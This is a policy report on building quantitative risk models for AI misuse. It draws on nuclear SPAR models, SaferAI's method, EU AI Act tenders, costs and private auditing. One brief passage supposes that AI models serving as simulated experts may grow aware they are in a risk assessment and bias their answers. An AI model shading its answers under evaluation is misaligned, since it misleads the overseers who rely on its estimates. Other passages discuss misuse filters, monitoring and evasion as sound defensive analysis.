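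The trees already contained a path for each reactor. An earthquake cut the outside power, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami disabled the backup generators. Unit 1 lost its cooling almost at once. Units 2 and 3 followed a slower path because pumps that don't need the plant's main electricity supply kept water flowing for about 36 hours at Unit 3 and nearly 70 at Unit 2. Ma concluded that the SPAR model was robust and described a complicated accident very reasonably.

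That is encouraging, but it is a weak test, because Ma already knew what had happened and looked for the paths that fitted. The comparison also doesn't show whether the SPAR model would have given those paths the right probability.

Ma also found that the SPAR model left out the hydrogen explosions that wrecked the reactor buildings and the radioactive material that escapes when operators vent the containment. The model put all three reactors in its category for large early releases, but Units 2 and 3 probably belonged in the late category. Officials reported the first evacuations complete after about 18 hours, while Unit 3's release came at about 46 hours and Unit 2's came later.

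Part of the timing error arose because the SPAR model treated each reactor separately. The authorities had ordered the evacuation because of Unit 1, which gave people more time to get away from the other two. The reactors also affected one another, as when the explosion at Unit 1 opened a panel in the building around Unit 2 and slowed the work of restoring power.

### When several steps are uncertain together

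AI risk models can also go wrong by treating connected events as independent. For example, an attacker might use a new AI model that nobody has tested thoroughly to carry out a two-step attack. If the model is good at hacking, the attacker will get through each step 80 percent of the time. If it is poor, the figure is 20 percent. Both cases are equally likely, so the average for each step is 50 percent.

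An analyst who treats the doubts about the two steps as unrelated multiplies the averages and gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the same skill decides both steps. Either both probabilities are 0.8 or both are 0.2, so the right answer is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2}{2} = 0.34.$$

The general rule is

$$\text{average}(p_1 \times p_2) = \text{average}(p_1) \times \text{average}(p_2) + \text{covariance}(p_1, p_2),$$

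where the covariance measures how far the two probabilities rise and fall together, and here equals 0.09. The error grows with every step. For five such steps, the analyst would get about 3 percent when the right answer is about 16 percent.

Jackson and colleagues think this is usual, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Yet most current risk models assume independence. Murray and colleagues partly account for the dependence by tying every estimate to test scores and taking all the values in each simulation run from one expert. But the simulation still varies each of that expert's values separately.

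Estimating the link between every pair of inputs would be a lot of work. Five inputs have ten pairs, and ten inputs, the number in the ransomware scenario that the human experts estimated, have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that the estimates of the links may be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. An easier check is to add one shared factor, such as the AI model's general skill at hacking, and see how much the total changes.

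### Experts, human and simulated

Murray and colleagues asked whether their nine human experts were less sure when they disagreed with the group. They scored each expert near 1 if the expert's ranges were widest where the best guess was furthest from the group average, and near 0 if the two were unrelated. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts evidently allowed for the chance that the others were right and some barely did, though an expert who disagrees with the group may be correct.

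The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the test tasks got harder. Some answers look like mistakes. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure a third as large. Another gave the same estimate for every test task, however difficult. With only nine experts, one careless answer can move the average a lot.

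The laboratory trial is a rare chance to compare a forecast of uplift with a measurement. The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but AI didn't visibly raise it. One trial in biology can't show that cybersecurity experts also overestimate uplift. Still, it is a reason not to assume that human experts are right when their estimates are higher than those of experts simulated by an AI model.

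Simulated experts are attractive mainly because few people know both AI and a field such as cybercrime well, and nine detailed scenarios need thousands of estimates. An AI model can produce these quickly and update them whenever a new AI model comes out. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities never differed from the human experts' by more than 15 percent.

The five simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did. That might be real agreement, or it might be because one AI model answered five times under different names. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI model that could do a harder task than from one that could do only easier tasks, which can't be right because the instructions said the more capable model could do all the easier tasks too. The human experts didn't make this mistake in their totals, perhaps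 because they saw all the tasks at once.

Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the AI model making the estimates is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. As AI models improve, they may become more aware that they are taking part in a risk assessment, which could bias their answers. Officials may also trust an AI model's estimate less than a person's, even if it is just as accurate.

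An institute could reduce these problems by asking AI models from several developers the same questions, and never relying on a developer's own AI model to estimate that developer's risks. It could also ask the simulated experts to predict the result of a trial before anyone publishes it, as Parry and colleagues did with people.

### When criminals and companies react

Fabien, the LessWrong reader who would rather ask experts for the yearly total, had a deeper complaint about SaferAI's method, which he thought gave up "crucial considerations" for a tidy calculation. These included criminals rushing into profitable crimes, the spending on defence that follows, attackers running out of easy victims, the chance that governments step in when losses mount, and defenders being able to use AI to find flaws in their own software.

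The invented fraud example shows how much such reactions matter. If companies tighten their payment checks, so that the checks miss 25 percent of false requests instead of 40 percent, the expected harm falls from $66 million to about $41 million. If the profits attract 400 criminals rather than 250, the expected harm rises to about $106 million. If both occur, the two changes happen to cancel out and the expected harm stays at $66 million.

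SaferAI's representative agreed that the risk models' biggest drawback was probably that they were static. The representative doubted that experts would do better if asked only for the total, since they would have to work through all these reactions in their heads. Murray and colleagues say they left out new defences because attackers tend to adopt AI sooner than defenders. That assumption is fair for the next twelve months but poor for the next five years.

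Fabien also argued that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, multiplying their answers hides a disagreement that the result should show. The representative replied that people answering a broad question may each imagine a different attack, and that narrow questions separate such misunderstandings from real differences of opinion. But the representative conceded that the mixture of imagined attacks might be useful, just as the average of many guesses can beat most individual guesses, and that SaferAI hadn't tested this.

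Fabien seems to have the better case on accuracy, at least for crimes that change quickly. His objection matters less to an institute that wants to find out why its figure differs from a developer's, because a single total wouldn't show the reason. SaferAI also hopes to use each method to correct the other. If the multiplication gives $66 million and the same experts put the total at $40 million, they are allowing for something that the formula leaves out, and the institute can ask them what it is.

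### How quickly the figures go stale

Building these reactions into the risk model would mean estimating many more numbers. Jackson and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to keep the risk model simple and update it often. How often it needs updating depends largely on how fast AI models improve, and estimates of that speed have gone out of date within months.

The UK's AI Security Institute measures the length of cyber tasks that AI models can finish on their own, counted in the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months, a figure announced in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two new models, Claude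 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

The tasks get almost three times longer in a year at the first rate and almost six times longer at the second. The 4.7-month estimate looked solid when AISI made it, since leaving out any one AI model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the next two AI models outperformed the trend it implied.

AISI was also running out of hard tasks. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. By comparison, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which set the Cybench score in SaferAI's October 2025 results, can complete tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes with 80 percent reliability.

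A SPAR model may go more than five years without a major update and still describe mostly the same pumps and valves. If AI capability kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would double 14 times in five and a half years. AISI stresses that its curve is not a forecast, but even much slower growth would make a five-year-old estimate of AI capability useless.

New test scores keep a risk model like SaferAI's current only until an AI model solves every task in the test. After that, the risk model gives the same figure for every later AI model, however much better it is. The numbers about criminals also go out of date, though more slowly. Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Clop used to lock its victims' files as well as steal them, but now increasingly just steals them. A scenario that includes the locking step does not describe attacks that only steal files.

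The workshop participants didn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but most thought it should be updated after certain events as well as on a schedule. These events include the arrival of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, and evidence against one of the risk model's assumptions. In some cases, waiting for a product launch would be too late. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version that completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on company networks, one of which no AI model had finished before.

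Jackson and colleagues also suggest keeping a list of every assumption, with the evidence for it and how confident the analysts are in it. When new information arrives, the staff can see which numbers it affects.

### What the figures are good enough for

How good a risk model has to be depends on its use. According to Jackson and colleagues, a rough or partial estimate may be enough to decide which protective measure to try first, while enforcing a limit on risk may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound. Two risk models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank protective measures in the same order. Murray and colleagues likewise recommend using their results to set priorities rather than for the dollar totals.

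An institute can test whether such a ranking holds if its estimates are wrong. In the invented fraud, suppose it must choose between safeguards that keep three in four criminals from getting the AI model's help and better payment checks that stop a quarter of the frauds that now succeed. With the uplift at $46 million, the safeguards save $34.5 million a year and the checks save $16.5 million. If the institute has counted two and a half times too many criminals throughout, both savings shrink in proportion and the safeguards still save more. If it has overestimated only the uplift, the order can change, and the payment checks save more once the uplift is below $10 million.

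The estimate would have to be nearly five times too high to change the ranking, which is a wide margin. But the human and simulated experts differed by more than a factor of ten on some estimates of uplift, so even a ranking needs this kind of check. The institute could also check the ranking against a second risk model with a different structure. If the safeguards rank first in both, it can be more confident, and if they don't, it can look for the assumption that causes the difference.

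Comparing an AI model with its predecessor is also fairly reliable if the institute uses the same scenarios and the same experts' estimates for both. A mistake in the number of victims or the cost of an attack affects both results equally and largely cancels out. For the same reason, an institute could compare two developers' AI models with more confidence than it could estimate the risk of either one.

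The figures can also serve as a reason to ask a developer questions, as the reviewers of SPAR models recommended for the NRC.

Declaring an AI model safe would take much more than this, because the institute would have to know that the scenarios its risk model leaves out add little risk. Enforcing an exact limit would be nearly as hard, because a developer whose estimated risk came out 30 percent above a legal limit could reasonably argue that a different panel of experts would have put it below.

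## Who is building such models now, and what do they cost?

No government is known to run a set of reference risk models for AI the way the NRC runs its SPAR models. The European Union has come closest. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for "Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety". Under this tender, outside organisations build risk models and related tests for the AI Office, covering five dangers from general-purpose AI.

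The budget is small for work of that scope. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) put it at €9 million in early May, and the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave a more exact €9,080,000. The listings site licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) shows an estimated €9,330,000 for the formal notice of July 2025. These are advance estimates, so the winning bids may have been lower. Werner's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) says the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund.

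### What the Commission ordered

The European Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, splits the work into six lots. Five each cover one danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which Werner describes as including social disruption and the erosion of democratic processes. The sixth pays for software, cloud computing support and methods for running tests in which an AI model acts over many steps.

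Contractors on the five risk lots share a list of tasks, though the amount of each varies by lot:

- They hold several workshops with the AI Office and produce a risk model, risk scenarios and thresholds, which then guide the choice of tests.
- They write new tests that only the Commission may see, and fit existing public tests into the same framework.
- They draw up a reference procedure and a reporting template for assessing risk with those tests.
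- They carry out more complex studies on request, such as red teaming and uplift studies.
- They brief the AI Office regularly on new AI models, sources of risk, safeguards, incidents, and better ways of drawing out what an AI model can do.

The private tests would address one weakness of public scores, that developers can train for a test they have seen. They would also make the Commission's conclusions harder to dispute, because a developer that scored badly could not check whether the questions were good.

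The thresholds could be just as useful, because companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice define their own tiers of risk. If the AI Office had its own threshold for, say, help with making a pathogen, it could see whether a company had set its tier unusually high.

The notice mentions risk models, but not probabilities or expected harm. Under that wording alone, a contractor could deliver a diagram of the routes to a biological attack without any numbers. The detailed specifications may be stricter.

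### Who won the contracts

The Commission's notice came before the bidding and names no winners. The contractors below come from the winners' own announcements.

| Lot | Subject | Contractors named in the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN weapons | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | None |
| 3 | Loss of control | None |
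| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead not named |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6 | Software for agent tests | None |

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it had won this lot. Over three years, its consortium will give the AI Office threat models, tests for the scenarios it identifies, and assessments of frontier AI models. The consortium includes SaferAI, whose researchers wrote the six-step method for putting numbers on AI risk, so a quantitative risk model is more likely here than in the other lots. But SaferAI has published results from that method for cyberattacks, which happen often enough to provide a baseline, while CBRN attacks are usually too rare to provide one.

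SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that assesses biological threats, will bring its existing Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework and write new tests for the scenarios that existing ones don't cover. It will also measure how well human experts do on the tests, which helps to interpret an AI model's score. A model that answers 60 percent of the questions correctly does better than virologists if they average 40 percent, but worse if they average 90. This comparison still doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from using the model.

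Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, leads the sociotechnical lot. Its project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. It plans to produce a risk-modelling approach, a "technical compliance toolkit" and a system of regular risk reports. Harms such as the erosion of democracy are probably the hardest of the five to break into a chain of steps with a probability for each, and the announcement doesn't explain how the group will try to do this.

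About eight months passed between the first reports of the tender and that January meeting. At the rate AISI measured in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that AI models could finish alone would have more than tripled in that time. A government that buys its risk models through ordinary tenders will get them late, so the contract has to allow for changes to the specification after work starts.

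### How close this comes to a SPAR model

The division of labour resembles the NRC's, with a specialist outside body building the risk models and the regulator using them. The reference procedure and reporting template could serve the same purpose as the SPAR models' shared conventions. If the AI Office also persuaded developers to use the template, it could compare their assessments with its own, entry by entry.

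The biggest difference is that a SPAR model produces a core damage frequency, while the main product of the EU tender may be a set of test scores with thresholds. In the tender, the risk models come first and the tests follow from them. The notice doesn't mention a tool that officials could use to change an assumption and recalculate the risk. The shared software in the sixth lot runs tests, so it isn't a counterpart of the NRC's SAPHIRE program.

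Idaho National Laboratory also builds every SPAR model, while the EU has separate lots for each danger and at least two lead contractors. Unless the AI Office imposes common definitions, "severe" could mean a hundred deaths in one risk model and a billion euros of damage in another. The EU contracts are also temporary: Technopolis finishes in December 2028, and the notice doesn't cover who would maintain its work afterwards. The NRC, by contrast, has relied on the same laboratory since the late 1990s.

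By late 2026, neither the Commission nor its contractors appear to have published a risk model, scenario or threshold from the tender. Some of this is deliberate, because the new tests are private and a detailed scenario for a biological attack would be dangerous to publish. But the AI Office has co-written a paper with the Commission's research centre on how tests can give meaningful information about risk without excessive burden (European Commission, *New paper in Science*, 2026). The AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, seven months into a three-year programme, so the first cases may well come before the risk models are finished.

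Charity has paid for some of the work. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI for manipulation tests it is developing for the AI Office's consortium, and $200,000 to Apart Research, another non-profit, to run manipulation tests for the Office before August. Founders Pledge, which directs donors' money to such projects, says that the AI Office has the mandate to enforce standards on manipulation but lacks the capacity, though it has an interest in describing a gap that its grants fill. Still, the FAR.AI grant alone is close to what an average lot would pay a whole consortium in a year, which suggests that €9 million doesn't pay for very much of this work.

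### British and American contracts

Britain has bought risk assessment advice on a much smaller scale. On 2 October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, paid SaferAI £63,542.92 to review AISI's risk assessment methods. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), the award notice, records a single bid and gives "absence of competition for technical reasons" as the reason for not inviting other bidders. It doesn't specify which methods SaferAI would review, and the findings don't seem to be public.

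SaferAI, a small organisation in Paris, has reviewed the British institute's methods, is helping to build a European risk model, and has published the leading method for quantifying AI risk. This overlap probably reflects how few people do this work. It also means that a mistake in SaferAI's method could end up in two governments' assessments, and those assessments would then appear to confirm each other.

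It isn't publicly clear whether AISI has a team that quantifies the pathways it has mapped from capability to harm. Its outside contracts appear to be mostly for testing. For example, DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* is a notice for a partner to help AISI with research and tests on hacking and on AI models that act on their own.

The known American spending is also on tests. SecureBio had a contract for biological tests from the US centre, then called CAISI, before winning its European contract. According to Founders Pledge, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 directing the government to test frontier AI models for hacking ability before release, with up to 30 days of early access. Neither the contract nor the order is for building a risk model.

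However, the centre has adopted a common format that the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, designed for recording test results. An institute could use the format to check that two scores came from comparable test conditions before entering them in a risk model.

### What the NRC pays

The best public cost figures for an established programme come from a 2017 audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, which examined the NRC's comparison of SPAR models with licensees' PRAs. The NRC's research office, which manages the SPAR contracts, had estimated costs in a short summary, and the office that oversees reactors had estimated them in a more detailed analysis.

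| Financial year | Estimate by | Keeping SPAR models | Using licensees' PRAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Research office | $3.0m | $7.9m to switch, then $3.2m a year |
| 2019 | Reactor office | $5.4m | $6.5m to $16.9m |
| 2025 | Reactor office | $4.5m | $4.9m to $6.6m |

The research office estimated that switching to the licensees' PRAs would have cost the NRC $7.9 million at the start and then $0.2 million a year more than it was already spending, so the switch would never have paid for itself. The reactor office expected the gap to narrow, but even its lowest estimate for the licensees' PRAs was still higher than the cost of SPAR in 2025.

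The fall in SPAR's cost from $5.4 million to $4.5 million looks like a saving, but it probably isn't one. The reactor office used a 3 percent discount rate, which counts money spent later as worth less. A steady $5.4 million a year, discounted over six years, gives

$$\frac{\$5.4\text{ million}}{1.03^6} \approx \$4.5\text{ million.}$$

The office therefore seems to have expected no savings at all from experience.

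None of these numbers is firm. The reactor office never finished its analysis, and the managers who made the decision saw only the research office's summary, which the auditors said could not support a formal agency position. Staff had to estimate licensees' labour costs from public data. They also identified costs they couldn't express in dollars, such as the perceived loss of independence and the effect on other federal agencies that use SAPHIRE. Including these would probably have made the licensees' PRAs look even more expensive.

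According to the audit, the agreement with Idaho National Laboratory had a ceiling of about $11.1 million as of March 2017. It ran from December 2011 to September 2019 and covered model and data updates, work on SAPHIRE, help for users, and SPAR models for new reactors. That averages at most $1.4 million a year, less than half of even the research office's $3.0 million, so much of the cost seems to lie outside the laboratory. The reactor office's analysis had separate categories for contracts, users and training, and included items such as a help desk.

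Spread across the 75 SPAR models in use in 2015, $3.0 million to $5.4 million a year is about $40,000 to $72,000 per model. That is cheap, but it covers only maintaining existing models. The audit gives no figure for building them.

### What an AI version might cost

The EU tender comes to about €3.1 million a year if its €9.33 million is spread over three years, which is similar to the NRC's $3.0 million to $5.4 million. The EU figure covers new risk models and tests but not the salaries of AI Office staff, while the NRC estimates cover users and training but not the original construction. Judging by these figures, a government could probably start a programme for a few million euros or dollars a year, but they aren't enough to estimate a range for running a complete one.

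It is easier to see what would push the cost up. Let *K* be the yearly cost of permanent staff and software, *S* the number of scenarios, *r* the number of times a year that experts estimate each one, *e* the cost of one such round, *M* the number of AI models tested in a year and *t* the cost of testing each. The yearly cost is

$$C = K + S \times r \times e + M \times t.$$

Murray and colleagues used nine scenarios for cyberattacks. Nine for each of the EU's five dangers would make 45. The other inputs here are invented. One expert round per scenario, at $80,000 each, would cost $3.6 million. Testing 15 AI models a year at $100,000 each would cost $1.5 million. Adding $2 million for staff and software would bring the total to $7.1 million.

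| Change | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| As above | $7.1m |
| 15 scenarios instead of 45 | $4.7m |
| 30 AI models instead of 15 | $8.6m |
| Two expert rounds a year instead of one | $10.7m |

Doubling the number of AI models assessed adds less to the cost than doubling the rounds of expert questioning. An institute can enter a new AI model's test scores in an existing risk model without consulting the experts again. It has to go back to them when the best AI models solve every task in a test, because the experts' answers referred to those tasks. Fast progress therefore adds the cost of writing a harder test and of asking experts what a score on it implies. The NRC completed only six significant updates in 2015, so its cost per risk model is a poor guide to the cost of a programme that would have to revise all 45 every year.

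The experts' time may be a small part of a round's cost. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, nine people each made 50 estimates twice, or 900 in all. Assuming, for illustration, that each estimate took five minutes and experts were paid $200 an hour, that is 75 hours and $15,000. Recruiting experts is harder, since only about one in five of those approached agreed to take part. Somebody also has to build the baseline first and analyse the answers afterwards. Britain paid £720,000 for an organisation to recruit experts for the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report and deliver it, according to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025). That contract covers a whole report rather than a few numbers, but it shows that organising specialists can be expensive.

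Using simulated experts would make each round cost very little, reducing the example's cost to about $3.5 million. But simulated and human experts differed so much on the number of attackers that an institute would need to keep some human rounds as a check.

The formula leaves out human uplift trials, which could cost more than everything else. Repeating Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial with enough people to detect a doubling of the success rate would take about 700 participants. At an invented $500 a week for each, that is

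$$700 \times 8 \times \$500 = \$2.8\text{ million}$$

before paying for a laboratory, for one danger and one set of AI models. An average lot in the EU tender is worth about €1.6 million over three years. The uplift studies that the AI Office can order on request will therefore probably be small.

The hypothetical $7.1 million would take up most of the American centre's $10 million annual budget, leaving little for the testing it already does. It would be around 9 percent of AISI's budget, which is about eight times as large.

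## Who should keep the model, and what should follow from a disagreement?

A government that can afford a reference risk model still has to decide whether to keep it itself. Developers, independent researchers and private auditors could each do part of the job, and the choice affects what an institute can do when its estimate differs from a developer's.

No prominent person or group seems to advocate a direct AI counterpart of the SPAR models. Recent accords, bills and audit proposals mostly leave the risk calculation to the companies or don't assign it to anyone.

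### A government risk model

NRC managers thought that accepting licensees' results would compromise the agency's independence, and the same argument applies to AI. In Britain, however, the body best placed to keep the model, the AI Security Institute, doesn't want a regulator's role. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and hopes to work with them on best practice that could later inform formal standards.

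This position doesn't rule out a reference risk model. AISI could run one and tell a developer that its figures differ from the model's, without requiring the developer to do anything. The developer could then ignore the result.

Working closely with developers also creates a conflict of interest. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that one organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. If AISI staff had helped a company design its fraud monitoring, they would be inclined to think it worked, and a low estimate of the remaining risk would make their advice look good. Staff who had helped the company choose its scenarios would also find it hard to notice a missing one. The Commons committee's plan for a separate regulator would put some distance between advising developers and judging them, although AISI would still supply the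 evidence.

The same rule would affect contractors. SaferAI presumably couldn't audit G42, because it helped write G42's safety framework. The field is so small that a strict rule might leave some developers without a qualified auditor.

### Developers first, outsiders second

Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce at least a first version of the risk models. Outside evaluators would then validate, challenge or extend the models with independent information. Developers would bear most of the cost and have to write down their assumptions. California's law rests on a similar division of labour. *Trust but Verify* justifies this division by pointing out that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise.

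The developer's half of this arrangement already exists at some companies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that an AI model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An internal advisory group may review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, so everyone involved belongs to OpenAI or its foundation.

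An outsider could avoid inheriting the developer's omissions by writing a separate list of scenarios, with rough estimates, before opening the developer's file. That takes more time than reading the file, and a reviewer the developer pays by the day might have trouble getting the extra time approved. A public body with its own reference risk model would already have done this work.

### Several risk models and a panel

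Other participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses results from many independently developed climate models and presents a common view. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus that AI will also need more than one risk model.

Combining the results is harder than it sounds. Suppose three groups put the yearly uplift from the invented fraud at $5 million, $20 million and $65 million. The plain average is $30 million. Weather forecasters often give more weight to the forecasts that have done best in the past. With weights of 50, 40 and 10 percent, the average here would be

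$$0.5 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 65 = \$17\text{ million.}$$

Forecasters can work out such weights because they find out every day who was right. AI risk modellers might eventually get a similar record from fraud losses, but not from biological attacks. For rare harms, a panel would do better to report all three figures and explain why they differ.

The IPCC also has weaknesses that an AI panel would probably share. Because it works by consensus, governments that prefer low estimates can put pressure on it, and according to Jackson and colleagues its publications have tended to understate the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of projections. AI developers would have at least as strong an interest in low estimates. Each full assessment also takes years, during which developers would release several generations of AI models. A panel could review the structure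 of the risk models once a year, but it couldn't respond to each release.

### Private auditors

Private auditing has the most political support. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with four layers of checks. Each company sets up internal controls, has an internal team check them, hires an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and has a board committee oversee the reports. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the document isn't legally binding, names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for their tests. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord as saying it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws".

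Some of the gaps may soon close. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports a White House announcement that the companies will set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027. Illinois has its own audit law. Dario Amodei has promised, in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has said it will match this. These evaluators could see the logs and failure counts that an institute lacks, although after a few months they might come to share the company's assumptions.

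Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", which is different from assessing how much risk remains. A fraud monitor designed to catch half of all criminals would pass such an audit by catching half of them, even if nobody had estimated how much harm the other half could do.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for private auditing. They don't want companies to assess themselves, and they doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity and agility to assess them. Brundage's own organisation, AVERI, works on AI auditing, so it has an interest in who does the auditing. The proposal is more demanding than the accord. Auditors would see non-public material such as training processes, governance records and the AI models' internals, and would choose their own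 measures instead of confirming the company's. Their findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held.

Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. The level would matter a great deal to an institute putting an audit result into its risk model, because a lowest-level report that safeguards stop 90 percent of misuse may largely repeat the company's own claim.

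Supporters of auditing disagree about who should choose the auditor. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, praises the accord for letting companies pick their auditor without government licensing. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could punish companies that break their public promises. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, calls for rules on auditors because careless firms could otherwise undercut careful ones.

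Letting a developer choose its own auditor is risky even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors would estimate that a developer's safeguards stop 45, 55, 60, 70 and 85 percent of the uplift from the fraud. Their average is 63 percent, which leaves about $17 million of the $46 million. If the developer hires the auditor with the highest estimate, the published figure is $6.9 million.

Jackson and colleagues suggest research into assigning evaluators at random. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Such a body could use a reference risk model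 to decide which auditors to inspect first, such as one whose clients' risk estimates were always far below the public estimate.

### Tracing a gap to one input

An institute and a developer agree that an AI model without safeguards would add $46 million a year to the harm from the invented fraud. The developer thinks its safeguards stop 90 percent of this and reports $4.6 million. The institute assumes they stop 50 percent and gets $23 million.

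Before arguing about a fivefold gap, the developer and the institute should check that they are measuring the same thing. Adding the $20 million baseline to both figures gives $24.6 million and $43 million, so the institute's total is less than twice the developer's. If the developer had reported the uplift and the institute the total, their figures would have been far apart even with identical assumptions.

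Next, someone puts the institute's inputs into the developer's calculation one at a time. Here only one input differs, so a single swap raises the result from $4.6 million to $23 million. In practice several would differ. Suppose the institute also estimates the average theft with AI at $1.2 million instead of $1.1 million. That raises the uplift without safeguards to $52 million.

| Inputs | Remaining uplift per year |
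|---|---|
| All the developer's | $4.6m |
| The institute's average theft, the rest the developer's | $5.2m |
| The institute's safeguards figure, the rest the developer's | $23m |
| Both of the institute's | $26m |

The difference in average theft accounts for $0.6 million of the gap on its own, and the difference in safeguards accounts for $18.4 million. The other $2.4 million appears only when both change, because the two inputs are multiplied together. The sides can wait until another year to settle the average theft.

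A figure like 90 percent usually combines several claims, so the next step is to split it. Suppose that the developer relies on filters that refuse suspicious requests and on monitoring that closes suspicious accounts. The share of criminals who still get the AI model's help is then

$$\text{share past the filters} \times (1 - \text{share that monitoring catches}).$$

Both sides have tested the filters and agree that half of criminals can get past them. The developer believes that its monitoring catches 80 percent of those, so it estimates that 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of criminals get past both. The institute has never seen the monitoring work and assumes it catches no one, so its estimate is 0.5. The estimates differ only because of the monitoring, so the institute knows to ask for evidence of how well it works.

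A blind test with 50 undercover accounts, like the one that could help count fraudsters, would settle the disagreement. Testers who have already beaten the filters should run the accounts, since criminals who are good at evading one defence may be good at evading the other. If monitoring catches 30 of the 50 accounts (60 percent), the remaining share is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the uplift is $9.2 million. With only 50 accounts, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 72 percent. The uplift would then be between $6.4 million and $12.4 million, a range that excludes both sides' original figures.

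The institute also has to decide what counts as catching misuse. An account that the developer closes after six weeks may already have produced a hundred convincing requests, and its owner may open another the same afternoon.

Even the best possible test can leave part of a gap between the two estimates when the two sides define the risk differently. Suppose that a third of the criminals whom the developer stops get equally good help from an open-weight AI model. The remaining share rises from 0.2 to about 0.47, and the uplift from AI as a whole is about $21.5 million, of which the developer's own product contributes only $9.2 million. The total matters to a government deciding how much to spend on fraud prevention, but the product's contribution matters more when a regulator judges the developer.

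Disagreements about other inputs would need other evidence. Bank records could settle a disagreement about the average amount stolen, and a trial in which volunteers write payment requests with and without AI could narrow a disagreement about the success rate. No test exists for the number of criminals AI will attract next year, so the institute can only publish a range, explain which value it used, and say what evidence would change that value.

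### What the institute could do next

Asking for evidence comes first because it is the least burdensome step. In the example, the institute would ask how many accounts the monitoring flagged, how long each stayed open, and how often staff overruled the system. A developer's lawyers may hesitate to answer, since a written admission that monitoring misses 40 percent of fraudsters could be used in a lawsuit. Jackson and colleagues report support for safe harbours, which legally protect people who disclose risks in good faith. Some workshop participants preferred a trusted third party outside both government and industry. Their example was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which NASA collects safety reports that companies hesitated to give directly to the regulator.

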